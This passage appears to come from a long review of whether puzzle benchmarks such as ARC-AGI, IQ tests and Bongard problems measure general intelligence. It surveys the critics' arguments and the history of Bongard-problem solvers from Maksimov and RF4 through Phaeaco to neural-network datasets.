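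Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so an AI that matches the human on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. The first level is a kind of tutorial, which a player can sometimes pass by luck.

An action in this scheme is a unit of experience, so the score is fairly close to the $E$ in Chollet's denominator. It does not capture priors, which the foundation tries to hold equal by keeping letters, numbers, familiar objects and anything resembling an existing game out of the designs. This seems to have worked on some models, at least in that their extra knowledge did not help. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept mistaking the games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted actions on the wrong rules. The score also leaves out how long a model reasons between moves, which is unlimited,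 though the leaderboard shows the cost of each run next to the score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once the best models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. Before the benchmark's launch, the organisers had wrongly expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from machines even when machines could finish the games.

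### What the organisers claim

ARC Prize says on its website that its benchmark "measures general intelligence through skill acquisition efficiency". *ARC-AGI-3* says the official leaderboard should help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". These are strong versions of the progress claim. The foundation's main evidence is that ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low for years while language models grew enormously, then rose when models that reason at length before answering appeared in late 2024. Useful coding agents followed within about a year. On this account, ARC detected an important change in AI that other tests missed.

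The organisers do not claim that solving ARC would be enough to show general intelligence. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving it would not mean artificial general intelligence had arrived, but that people could be very confident it had not arrived while the benchmark remained unsolved. This last point follows almost directly from the foundation's definition of such a system as one that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People can learn these games, so a system that cannot learn them does not qualify. ARC is therefore a good way to refute a premature announcement, but it does not show that a system halfway up the scale is halfway to general intelligence, or even closer than one with a lower score.

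ARC Prize kept to this position when GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. It called the result meaningful progress toward generalisation but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

Chollet's own view has shifted, mostly on what solving the puzzles would prove. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he suggested that a program with human-level skill at ARC would let people teach a machine a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations, including tasks that normally need human-like fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). He thought the range of uses might be nearly as wide as that of human thought. This is close to the sufficiency claim, but he called it "highly speculative" and compared it to the AI pioneer Allen Newell's hopes for chess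 in 1973. He also warned that ARC might have shortcuts he had not foreseen.

By January 2025, after an early version of OpenAI's o3 model had done well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet was describing the test as the most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible. He said that passing it showed a system had some fluid intelligence, but gave little indication of how much, or how close it was to a person's. This is a much smaller claim than the one in 2019, and he made it after a machine had come close to passing, so critics have some reason to say that he moved the goalposts. That criticism is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because its organisers said at launch that a top score would not prove general intelligence.

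Chollet still uses test scores to judge progress toward general intelligence. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he responded to Astra's results by saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for general intelligence.

The foundation now says the series aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it expects to replace each version as AI improves. Scores on different versions therefore cannot be compared directly, and each version is informative only for a while. ARC-AGI-3 was informative for about six months, as scores rose from below 1% in March 2026 to nearly full marks in September. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had also passed the 85% mark on ARC-AGI-2. The organisers are considering tests of open-ended innovation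 and of AI that improves itself. Such tests would be hard to reconcile with the rule that an ordinary person should be able to solve every task without training, which is what made the comparison with human learning meaningful.

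## The case that such puzzles reward narrow pattern matching

ARC's organisers have replaced their test twice since 2019, partly because developers kept finding ways to prepare for it. People who doubt that visual puzzles reveal much about general intelligence would expect this to happen with any test built around one kind of question. Most of their arguments are older than ARC. Some come from researchers who gave human IQ tests to machines, and others from philosophers who watched early AI programs do well in simplified settings and then stall. Critics summarise their objection by saying that the puzzles reward "pattern matching", a phrase that lumps together several complaints.

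### One program for one kind of question

In 2003 David Dowe and P. Sanghi published a program that could take IQ tests. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes it as a quarter of a semester's work for a third-year undergraduate. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. Much of the code checked whether a row of numbers fit one of a few patterns, such as 7, 10, 13, 16 (add three each time) or 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19 (add the last two numbers, then two more). The program used the word list for questions that ask for a missing prefix or suffix. On other kinds of question, including those with pictures, it did no better than random guessing. It still scored above the human average of 100 on some of the tests.

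Dowe and his student wanted to show that IQ tests do not measure a machine's intelligence, and they did not think the program was intelligent. It could handle tests it had not been given in advance because people who write IQ tests reuse a handful of formats, and its programmer knew them.

The same thing happened with more ambitious programs. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues surveyed about thirty programs written since the 1960s, including Foundalis's Phaeaco. Very few could take more than one kind of test, and many had part of the solution built in. One solver for Raven's matrices, described in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, solved 56 of the 60 problems on the standard version. The average American 16-year-old solves about 49, according to Kunda (2020), in *AI, visual imagery, and a case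 study*. But people had already divided the pictures into objects for the program, and its developers had added special operations for certain kinds of problem.

Using more kinds of puzzle does not necessarily help. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn of a "big switch", a small program that recognises the kind of question and passes it to a routine written for that kind. Such a program could do well on a varied test and still fail on a new kind of question.

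A defender of Bongard problems can fairly reply that number series come in a few families, whereas the rule in a Bongard problem can be almost anything. But the C-test, a more principled test than the IQ test, has already failed in a similar way. It is the set of sequence puzzles that Chollet compared with ARC. José Hernández-Orallo, who helped devise it, hoped that grading the puzzles by algorithmic complexity would give intelligence a precise mathematical meaning, and people's scores did correlate strongly with their IQ scores. The undergraduate's program then did slightly better on it than people did.

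Kunda, who builds programs that solve Raven's matrices by manipulating images, has a better reply. She agrees that all these solvers are hand-crafted to some degree, but she blames the way researchers have used the tests. Someone solving a matrix puzzle has to work out what the question is, turn ink on paper into objects, recall useful knowledge about shapes and choose a method. The designers of most of the programs did several of these jobs themselves. People who grew up with multiple-choice tests hardly notice doing the first. Kunda concludes that the matrices remain unsolved as a test of whether a system can apply what it already knows to an unfamiliar kind of problem.

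If she is right, a high score would be meaningful when nobody had prepared the system for the test. Researchers can check for such preparation by reading a 960-line program, but they can't check a model trained on much of the internet that way, so the test itself has to be unfamiliar. The critics disagree about how to achieve this. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want software that generates new problems, so that no one can memorise them. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* recommends problems made by people, because a system can learn how the generator works instead of how to solve the problems. For systems that learn from millions of examples, this seems a greater danger than memorisation, though people produce puzzles much more slowly than software does.

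### Why a short test works for people

A person's performance on an hour of puzzles can help predict how well they will do many other things, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Psychologists call the common factor behind this tendency *g*, and Kunda notes that Raven's matrices are the best measure of it among tests with a single format. If a test correlates well with *g*, it hardly matters what the questions look like.

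Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that nobody can assume the correlations between human abilities hold for machines. A correlation has to be measured across a population, and they could not see what the population of machines would be, since a programmer can write a program with almost any mixture of strengths and weaknesses, even one that fails all the easy questions and answers all the hard ones. The human pattern was already a poor guide to the machines of the time. Completing series draws heavily on *g* in people, but a tiny program could do it. People can read distorted letters with almost no thought, but programs found this hard enough that websites used it to keep them out.

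In *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015) describe two further differences between people and machines. People who react faster to simple signals tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests, but nobody would rank computers by their reaction times. Practice also improves a person's score only to a limited extent, so the score is still informative if they have prepared, whereas a program can be built to score well on a test and do nothing else.

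Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski took nearly the opposite view. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2003), they proposed defining AI as the work of building machines that do well on psychological tests, an approach they called psychometric AI. They meant every established and validated test of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill, not just one kind of puzzle. One test asks people to think of unusual uses for tin cans, and another might ask why car tyres are made of rubber rather than plastic. Bringsjord and Schimanski thought that a machine able to pass all such tests would, as a side effect, be capable of much else.

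Bringsjord and Schimanski's robot, PERI, shows how hard it is to reach general intelligence one test at a time. Using a camera and a mechanical arm, it could solve a standard IQ task in which people arrange coloured blocks to match a picture. Its program divided the picture into pieces until each piece matched a block, so it worked on any puzzle of that sort. The next task on the list, putting jumbled pictures in order to tell a story, needed a different program. Bringsjord and Schimanski said they wanted PERI eventually to pass tests it had never seen, which would rule out switching between programs written for particular tests. Besold and colleagues object that even then nobody would know how to weigh the tests against one another, and that some very intelligent people, such as Stephen Hawking, would fail a few of them.

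The two sides largely agree on the narrower question of Bongard problems. By the standard of psychometric AI, solving a single kind of puzzle would never be enough. They still disagree about whether systems that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Researchers can now check this by comparing the scores of the many general-purpose models that can take the same tests. There was little to compare in 2012, when most programs did only one thing. But a correlation among today's models would hold only for systems built in similar ways. It would not apply to a program built only for the puzzles, and it might not apply to next year's models if their developers train them much harder on puzzles than on anything else.

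### Small worlds

The toy-world objection that Foundalis tried to answer has a long history. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe programs of the 1950s that solved simple puzzles and proved theorems in logic. Herbert Simon, one of their creators, announced that machines could now think, and he expected them soon to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In 1972 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the results and found them disappointing. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program that chooses among 50 operations at each step has 2,500 combinations to try for a two-step problem and more than 300 million for a five-step one. A method that works very well on small problems can therefore fail on slightly larger ones.

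In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland made a different criticism, aimed at SHRDLU, a program from about 1970 that could discuss and move coloured blocks in a simulated world. The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026) quotes him saying that this world resembles a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck". He imagined someone offering SHRDLU a squirt gun in exchange for a big red block. The program's vocabulary does not include "trade", and explaining it as a free exchange of property requires explaining "free", which leads to "act" and then to "people". A child would see at once that a second squirt gun is worth less than the first. Haugeland thought that no boundary could be drawn around what might matter to a trade, so a small world removed the problem that AI needed to solve.

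Even researchers who liked to study small, simplified worlds had doubts about puzzles. An early MIT *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* describes blocks and children's stories as better research subjects than the puzzles, games and theorems that AI had traditionally used.

The Universe of Discourse describes a February 2026 conversation in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, was asked to imagine a world of blocks and then offered Haugeland's trade. Claude first pointed out that it had no way to receive a squirt gun and offered to add a red block anyway. When told that they could simply declare who owned what, it accepted the deal and joked about using the gun to threaten uncooperative pyramids. Haugeland would surely have been satisfied with that. But Claude learned to do this from an enormous amount of text on all kinds of subjects rather than from blocks, more or less as Haugeland's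 argument would recommend.

The history also includes a method that seemed limited to toy problems but later grew beyond them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT wrote that perceptrons, the early neural networks, did well on very simple problems and got rapidly worse on harder ones. Most researchers then gave up on neural networks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that the mathematical proofs against them covered only single-layer networks. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers, made possible by changes to the early method and far more computing power.

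This objection is strongest against the claim that solving the puzzles leads to general methods, because a technique that works on twelve small drawings may not work on a street scene. It is much weaker against using the puzzles as a test. If a model uses what it learned elsewhere to solve a puzzle it was never trained on, the result doesn't depend on scaling up a method from puzzles to the real world.

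### What the puzzles leave out

Besold and colleagues quote David Wechsler, who developed some of the most widely used IQ tests, as defining intelligence as a general capacity to act with a purpose, think rationally and deal effectively with one's surroundings. A Bongard problem perhaps tests only rational thinking, since the solver has no purpose beyond answering and no surroundings to deal with.

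The puzzles also make little use of language. Bringsjord and Schimanski quote a 1987 book by Fischler and Firschein, who doubted that a good score on IQ tests would show a machine to be intelligent. They pointed out that the machine would need special preparation for each task, because nobody could explain a new one to it in ordinary conversation. Modern models have overcome that obstacle by learning language, which a program could not learn from the drawings in these puzzles.

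Bongard problems also leave out knowledge of the world. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* uses the concept of a bridge as an example. People readily understand a bridge made of ants, the bridge of a song, a bridge loan and a politician who calls himself a bridge to the next generation. They can also say what would happen if someone drove across a raised drawbridge. A Bongard problem could contrast shapes with and without a bridge, and a program could solve it without being able to do any of this.

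Defenders answer, as Chollet does, that the omissions are deliberate because solvers are easier to compare when they all need the same small stock of knowledge. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* adds that pictures and sentences from real life mean a great deal to human readers, who may then assume the machine understands them too. Abstract shapes reduce that risk. ARC-AGI-3 has put back action and goals, but not language or familiar objects.

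This is a good defence of the puzzles as one measurement among several. It does not support the sufficiency claim, because a test cannot show that a system has abilities the test was designed to exclude. It supports the progress claim only if the excluded abilities improve at about the same time as the tested ones.

### Made by people, for people

Besold and colleagues use the series 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 as an example of an intelligence-test question. Doubling each number and adding one gives the next, so the answer is 127. But for any other number, some formula produces the same five terms followed by that number. The question has a single right answer only because people find one formula much more natural than the others. Besold and colleagues complain that the person or machine taking the test gets no feedback about what counts as natural.

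Bongard problems rely on the same agreement, as the rival solutions to BP#4 showed. This is one reason Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call such tests "anthropocentric". Psychologists have refined IQ tests on people for more than a century, and the tests presuppose whatever nearly all people share. A very capable machine with different habits might do badly on them. Kunda adds that taking a test is a social practice. Experiments have found that describing an exam differently, for example as a "test" or a "puzzle", can change how well people do on it, depending on stereotypes about their race or gender.

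Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted a universal test instead, valid for people, animals and machines. It would take its tasks from mathematics and measure their difficulty by the length of the programs needed to solve them. In early trials, a simple algorithm could score better than people on a varied set of randomly generated tasks that it had not seen before. Removing human conventions from a test evidently does not stop narrow programs from passing it, and it takes away one reason to care about the result.

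The objection also depends on what one wants to measure. People will set most of the tasks that a generally intelligent machine has to handle, and they rarely spell out everything they mean, so a machine that reliably picks the rule people find natural has learned something useful. Bongard problems would be an unfair way to compare people with other animals, but few people use them for that.

### Mitchell's middle position

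Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who wrote *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of the sceptics' case and still recommends puzzles. She worked with Hofstadter on Copycat, a program that solved analogies between strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, for example, what should *xyz* change to? The solver can't replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, because nothing follows *z*, so it has to decide what "the same change" means. Mitchell and Hofstadter chose letters as a small setting in which to study how people see one situation as another.

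Mitchell defends such settings by comparing AI with other sciences, which begin by isolating the thing they want to study. She admits that researchers cannot always be sure they have isolated the right thing. Her main complaint is that they judge systems by their accuracy on a fixed set of problems, which does not show whether a system has formed a concept or found a shortcut. She cites a network that did well on a set of Raven-type puzzles after training on the answer choices alone.

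She is also unimpressed by networks that solve Raven's matrices after training on tens of thousands of them. The test is supposed to measure what someone has learned from life in general, so a person who practised that much would make it invalid. The networks also could not use the skill on any other task. She recommends that researchers give each system several kinds of puzzle with little or no special training, and vary how each concept appears. A system that recognises a rising sequence of three bars should also recognise one with twenty bars, or one in which something other than height increases.

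Her method is hard to fault, but it makes a lot of work for test makers. They need several kinds of new, hand-made problems, all kept secret and continually replaced. ARC's organisers do some of this, but only for one family of puzzles.

### What "pattern matching" means

The phrase "pattern matching" has changed its meaning over the years. Dreyfus and Dreyfus explain that in the 1960s many researchers treated pattern recognition and thinking as separate subjects and considered thinking more important. Yet pattern recognition was harder for machines. Programs could prove theorems fairly easily, while neural networks needed an immense amount of calculation to tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. Dreyfus and Dreyfus believed it was a mistake to rank thinking higher, because human experts rely heavily on telling patterns apart.

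When people now say that a system is "only" matching patterns, they may mean that it compares a new problem with stored examples and copies the nearest answer. They may mean that it uses a surface feature that happens to give the right result, as the decision tree did when it sorted BP#71 by tiny differences in perimeter. Or they may mean that it finds regularities of any kind. The last meaning is useless as a criticism, for the reason Hodges drew from Hofstadter's imagined program. In BP#155, one of Hofstadter's own puzzles, the curves are longer than the straight lines in the left-hand pictures and shorter in the right-hand ones. A program that searched for a similar stored picture and one that measured the curves and lines and compared the totals would both be looking for patterns, but only the second would solve the puzzle.

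Hodges suggests asking what kinds of pattern a system can find, how abstract they can be, and whether the system recognises them in new kinds of situations. Researchers can use these questions to test the charge that the puzzles reward narrow pattern matching, because a narrow method should fail in predictable ways. It should stop working when a detail irrelevant to the rule changes, and skill at one kind of puzzle should help little with another.

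Another check is to ask for the rule as well as the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with simple ARC-style tasks and sorted the rules into three main groups. Some captured the designer's intended idea, some fitted the examples for another reason, and some did not fit the examples. In one task the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. That rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

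Beger and colleagues classify such rules as different from the ones people were expected to find, not as incorrect. This distinction matters for the sceptics' case because a rule can be strange to people without being narrow. Gemini's rule is narrow because it depends on arbitrary colour numbers. If someone renumbered the colours, the intended rule would still work, but Gemini's might remove different shapes.

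This check has two difficulties. A model might state one rule and use another, although Beger and colleagues found that the answer agreed with the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined. Someone also has to judge what counts as the intended idea. Beger and colleagues sorted rules written by people in the same way, which any fair version of the test needs to do, since people also sometimes get the right answer for an odd reason.

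## How far programs built only for Bongard problems have got

Researchers have been writing programs specifically to solve Bongard problems for more than fifty years, and the best-known programs have solved at most about forty of the original hundred. These results bear on the method claim and on the sufficiency claim, which a narrow program would refute by solving all hundred.

The number of problems solved can mislead. Foundalis imagines a program that is just a numbered list of the answers to Bongard's hundred problems. When a person looks at a puzzle and types in its number, the program prints the answer. It scores 100 out of 100, but the person does all the visual work. A score therefore means little without knowing how much people did for the program beforehand.

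### Maksimov and RF4

Maksimov's 1975 program took pictures of 45 by 64 pixels as input and ran on a computer with about 64 kilobytes of memory. It searched for a combination of elementary operations that separated the two sides of a problem. To do this, it built a tree from each picture by applying some operations to the picture and then further operations to the results. Other operations measured an area or answered a yes-or-no question.

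The program also had to work out what counted as "large" or "many". It sorted the measurements into clumps, trying different numbers of clumps until they were tight enough. Maksimov found the tightness threshold by experiment and used it for every problem.

The program solved 48 problems, all designed by Maksimov rather than taken from Bongard's book. Foundalis considers it the most thorough attempt before his own, but he objects that some of the problems suited the machine better than people, such as one whose rule depended on the length of an elastic band stretched around the figure. He also objects that the computer had so little memory that Maksimov removed the parts of the program a given problem did not need, which gave the program a hint about where to look.

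The next program, RF4, had much better reported results. Saito and Nakano presented it in 1993 as a general method for searching through logical formulas, and they tried it on several subjects, including Bongard problems. They reported that it solved 41 of the hundred, taking a few seconds for each on a personal computer. For BP#6, it found that any figure with three angles belongs on the left. But Saito and Nakano had translated the drawings into logic by hand, so RF4 didn't have to process any images.

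Foundalis argues that translating the pictures into descriptions had already solved much of the problem. Describing a drawing as an outlined polygon with three angles nearly states the answer to BP#6. BP#85 contrasts three lines with five, so a translator who describes a triangle as three lines is supplying the answer. For the blobs in BP#20, the translator can either mention the two bulges, which is most of the solution, or trace the outline in a long string of tiny segments, which is too much for a program like RF4 to handle. Saito and Nakano printed no sample of their translated pictures, so nobody can check how much of the solutions the translations contained. Depeweg and colleagues suspect that Saito and Nakano left out the many facts about each picture that were true but irrelevant.

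RF4's score still suggests that once somebody has chosen a good description, a fairly simple search can find the rule for about forty of the problems. This fits Linhares's view that the hard part is coming up with the description.

### Phaeaco and thirty-one students

Foundalis wanted a program that would describe the pictures itself. His program, Phaeaco, takes each picture as 100 by 100 pixels and has two levels that run at the same time. One handles the raw image, and the other handles ideas about what the image contains.

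1. The lower level takes in pixels in random order and starts guessing before it has them all. A few dots in a row are enough for a weak guess that there is a line. More dots strengthen the guess, and guesses that get no support fade away.
2. The upper level builds a description of each picture as a network of linked items, such as an object, its three lines, their slopes and its area. Small pieces of code do this in a partly random order. Foundalis gave priority to the ones that check whether a shape is solid or outlined, because people notice such contrasts at once.
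3. The program combines the six descriptions on each side into one average pattern, which also records how much each feature varies.
4. It compares the two patterns. Something may be present on only one side, the shapes may differ, or a measurement may differ.
5. It checks the idea against all twelve pictures. In one run on BP#2, the areas on the left ran from 1,348 to 2,570 pixels and those on the right from 104 to 244. The ranges do not overlap, so "large" against "small" passed.
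6. If no idea passes, it goes back to individual pictures, preferring the simple ones. Because of the randomness, it may describe a picture differently the second time. It keeps a record of the ideas that failed and stops when it runs out of new ones.

Foundalis gave Phaeaco a basic vocabulary, including lines, curves and areas, and built in the concept of a Bongard problem. He also built in ellipses and circles, but the program could learn other shapes, such as triangles, from examples.

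To compare Phaeaco with people, Foundalis gave Bongard's hundred problems to 31 students at Indiana University, none of them studying mathematics, physics or computer science. They had an hour to type answers in their own words and earned ten cents for each correct one. He changed Bongard's order so that one problem would not prepare them for the next.

In his results, students averaged about 48 correct answers. More than half ran out of time, so they might have solved more with a longer session. Nobody solved BP#28, BP#68, BP#73 or BP#82, and only 10 of the 22 who reached BP#19, which has horizontal and vertical necks, found the rule. A perfect score on the hundred is therefore well above what an ordinary adult manages in an hour.

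Phaeaco solved 15 of the problems at least some of the time. Foundalis ran it 100 times on each, and it solved ten in more than half of the runs. Its success rate was sometimes close to the students'. On BP#4, convex against concave, it succeeded in 20% of runs, and 16% of the students found the rule. But on BP#56, where all the figures in a left-hand picture are outlined or all are solid, it succeeded in 19% of runs, and 71% of the students found the rule. Foundalis cautions that a close match does not show that people solve the problems as Phaeaco does.

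One episode is some evidence that the approach was more general than a set of tricks. After Foundalis added the code Phaeaco needed for BP#56, it could also solve BP#39, where the lines are nearly parallel, and BP#22, where the figures have nearly equal areas, with no further code. All three problems depend on the figures in a picture sharing some property, whatever its value. Foundalis says that this happened only once in the work on Phaeaco, though a defender of the puzzles would hope to see it often. He attributes this to Bongard rarely using the same idea in more than two or three problems.

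Phaeaco could not combine several properties in one rule, ignore shapes that were there only to distract, or see a circle partly hidden behind a triangle as a circle. Foundalis thought that enough further programming would one day let Phaeaco solve every Bongard problem that people can. It would be hard to tell from the outside whether a program extended in this way had become more intelligent or had just gained more abilities.

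### A grammar of rules

Depeweg and colleagues concentrated on the rules and kept the image processing simple. Standard routines find the separate figures in a picture, recognise circles, triangles and rectangles, and measure properties such as size, position and elongation. A grammar defines how to combine these into rules. For example, the rule for the right side of BP#27 in their notation is `>(OUTLINE(FIGURES), SOLID(FIGURES))`, meaning there are more outlined figures than solid ones.

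The program scores each rule with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(R \mid E) \propto P(E \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Here $R$ is a rule and $E$ is the set of twelve pictures. $P(R)$, the rule's probability before the program looks at the pictures, is higher for short rules and for rules that reuse parts. $P(E \mid R)$ is 0 unless the rule is true of every picture on one side and of none on the other, and is definitely true or false of each, in which case it is 1. The requirement that the rule be definitely true or false treats the puzzle as communication, so everything the rule mentions has to appear somewhere in the pictures.

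In BP#6, each left-hand picture has a triangle, each right-hand picture has a quadrilateral, and there are no circles. The rules "there is a triangle" and "there is a triangle or a circle" both fit. The grammar has 17 ways to name a set of figures or build one from others. Depeweg and colleagues' formula for $P(R)$ gives a rule that uses one of them a factor of 1/17. It gives a rule that uses three different ones (here "triangles", "circles" and "or") a factor of 1/(17 × 18 × 19), or 1/5,814. The shorter rule starts out 342 times as probable. The communication requirement then reduces the longer rule's probability to zero, because a designer who meant "or a circle" would have drawn a circle.

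In this example the preference for short rules was enough on its own. The requirement helps more when the intended rule is long, because the program has far more candidates to search. BP#79 asks whether a black circle is closer to a triangle or to an outlined circle, and the best rule the program found names shapes in three places. The grammar has four words for shapes ("figures", "circles", "triangles" and "rectangles"), so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to fill those places. None of the pictures has a rectangle, so the requirement rules out that word and leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. This makes a random guess more than twice as likely to be right, and the advantage grows with the length of the rule and the number of irrelevant words. The program searched by making random changes to a current rule, and kept 300,000 samples for each problem. Depeweg and colleagues say they could not get it to work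 until they added this kind of reasoning about the designer.

The three researchers tested their program on 39 of the hundred problems. They left out those with overlapping figures, those that need knowledge of the world (such as the letters in BP#100) and those whose rule their language could not express. They prepared clean, high-resolution pictures for the 39, and all three agreed that the program's solutions to 35 of them were reasonable.

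In the other four, the program found the intended rule but ranked a shorter one above it. The shorter rule for BP#48 worked only because of where the researchers had set an image-processing threshold. In BP#66, the program treated a chain of connected circles as one figure and found a reasonable rule for the wrong reason. *Solving Bongard Problems With a Visual Language and Pragmatic Constraints* (Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel, 2024), the later journal version, also gives the number as 35 and describes the method as still far from solving the problems as people do.

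The program differs most clearly from people in which problems are easy for it. It solved BP#28, which has more solid circles than outlined ones on the left, with triangles mixed in, but none of the 21 students who tried that problem found the rule. Such a rule is ordinary for a program that combines properties mechanically, but Foundalis thinks that people find such an arbitrary combination unattractive. All 31 students solved BP#84, in which small circles trace a larger outline and a square lies inside or outside it, but Depeweg and colleagues had to leave that problem out.

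### Programs that redraw the pictures

Sonwane, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *Using Program Synthesis and Inductive Logic Programming to solve Bongard Problems*, tried to reduce the vocabulary that people have to supply. They used DreamCoder, a system that learns to write programs. It starts with simple drawing commands, such as "move forward" and "pen up", and looks for a program that redraws each picture. When the same combination of commands keeps recurring, it turns the combination into a new command. The commands it created included ones for drawing a circle, a spiral and a polygon. Sonwane and colleagues then converted each drawing program into logical facts about where the pen was and what it did, and a second program looked for a rule that separated the two sides.

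The system solved 8 of the 14 Bongard concepts it was tested on, using new pictures instead of Bongard's own drawings. It could not find a program that drew five irregular lines, so it failed on BP#85, which Phaeaco solved in 94% of its runs. It also had no commands for solid shapes or arbitrary curves.

Some of the rules it found are odd. For BP#21, where one side has a small figure in each picture, the rule partly depends on a polygon whose side length is numerically less than its number of sides. This works for those pictures, but it compares two unrelated quantities and would fail if someone enlarged all the drawings. In 2026 Langenfeld and colleagues returned to solving the puzzles by writing programs, this time using a language model to write them.

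Researchers sometimes misreport how many problems the earlier systems solved. Sonwane and colleagues credit Depeweg and colleagues with solving 42, but Depeweg's team tried only 39. Foundalis gives RF4's total as 41 in his text and 43 in a diagram. The 41 is probably right, because he quotes it directly from Saito and Nakano.

| Program | What it worked from | Problems solved | Other totals in print |
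|---|---|---|---|
| Maksimov (1975) | Pixels | 48 of his own, none of Bongard's | None |
| RF4 (1993) | Logical descriptions written by hand | 41 of Bongard's 100 | 43, in a diagram by Foundalis |
| Phaeaco (2006) | Pixels | 15 of Bongard's 100 at least sometimes, 10 of them in most runs | "Around 10", in Depeweg and colleagues |
| Depeweg and colleagues (2018) | Clean pictures of 39 chosen problems | 35 | 42, in Sonwane and colleagues |
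| Sonwane and colleagues (2021) | New pictures for 14 of Bongard's concepts | 8 | None |

The totals do not show steady progress, because each program faced a different task. RF4 solved 41 problems, close to the students' average of 48, but it could not have solved any of them from the drawings themselves. The programs do show that narrow methods can solve a third or more of the hundred problems when people choose the vocabulary, and sometimes the problems, in advance. No program has come close to solving the whole set, so these results do not refute the sufficiency claim, though few people have tried.

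### Thousands of puzzles and a yes-or-no answer

None of these programs learned from a large collection of puzzles, as neural networks usually do, and Bongard's hundred puzzles are far too few for that. Sonwane and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a neural network failed to learn the concept behind BP#21 from 20,000 examples. People usually work out the concept from the twelve examples in the puzzle.

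Bongard-LOGO, NVIDIA's collection from 2020, has 12,000 problems of three types. The pictures on one side share a sequence of pen strokes in the first type, a recognisable shape in the second, and an abstract property such as convexity in the third. Learning a fixed label for each picture would not help a network much because, as *Toward human-level concept learning* explains, the same drawing can be an example of different concepts, depending on the other pictures in the problem. The survey *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* points out that Bongard-LOGO has no problems about relations. Many of Bongard's own problems depend on relations, such as whether a triangle is inside a circle or above it.

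The NVIDIA team found that the best learning methods of the time did much worse than people. The methods they tested chose the correct side for 52% to 71% of new pictures on average, according to the comparison in *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems* (Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas, 2023). Two later datasets use photographs. In Bongard-HOI, the concept is something a person is doing with an object, such as reading a laptop. Bongard-OpenWorld, by Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), allows any concept that can be put into words. The best system they tried scored 64%, and people scored 91%.

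Raghuraman and colleagues thought that researchers had been too quick to blame neural networks for such results. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and most methods did this for each picture without considering the others in the problem. Suppose that one number stands for "laptop" and is about 9 in every picture, while another stands for "reading" and is 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right. A method that compares the lists directly will be influenced most by the laptop number, which doesn't help distinguish the two sides.

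The remedy was to subtract from each number its average over the problem's example pictures, then divide by its typical spread. The reading number then becomes +1 on the left and −1 on the right, while the laptop number varies around 0 regardless of side. This involves no learning, and it raised the accuracy of existing methods by as much as 5 to 10 percentage points. The paper's best system, which added a network that processed all the examples together, reached 75.3% on Bongard-LOGO and 76.4% on Bongard-HOI, where the best earlier systems had scored between 66% and 69%.

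The comparison is fair only among systems with the same kind of image-processing network, so it does not show that simple methods beat larger models in general. Another team had reached 74.2% with a large vision-language model, but only on a small part of Bongard-HOI. On Bongard's own problems, Raghuraman and colleagues' system got 60.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

These percentages are not comparable with the earlier totals, because the datasets ask for a side and not for a rule in words. If a system really knows the rule in a fraction $p$ of cases and guesses in the rest, its expected score is

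$$\text{score} = p + \frac{1-p}{2}$$

A score of 60.8% then corresponds to knowing the rule about 22% of the time, 75.3% to about half the time, and the human score of 91% to 82% of the time. Even these figures may overstate how often the machines know the rule, because a system can do better than guessing without any rule by noticing that the new picture looks more like those on the left.

The new format has one advantage. In the original puzzles, a bad rule can fit all twelve pictures, as the decision tree's rule for BP#71 did, and only a human judge will notice. Testing the system on a thirteenth picture may expose such a rule. But a correct answer of "left" or "right" doesn't show which rule the system used, or whether it used one.

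### What carried over

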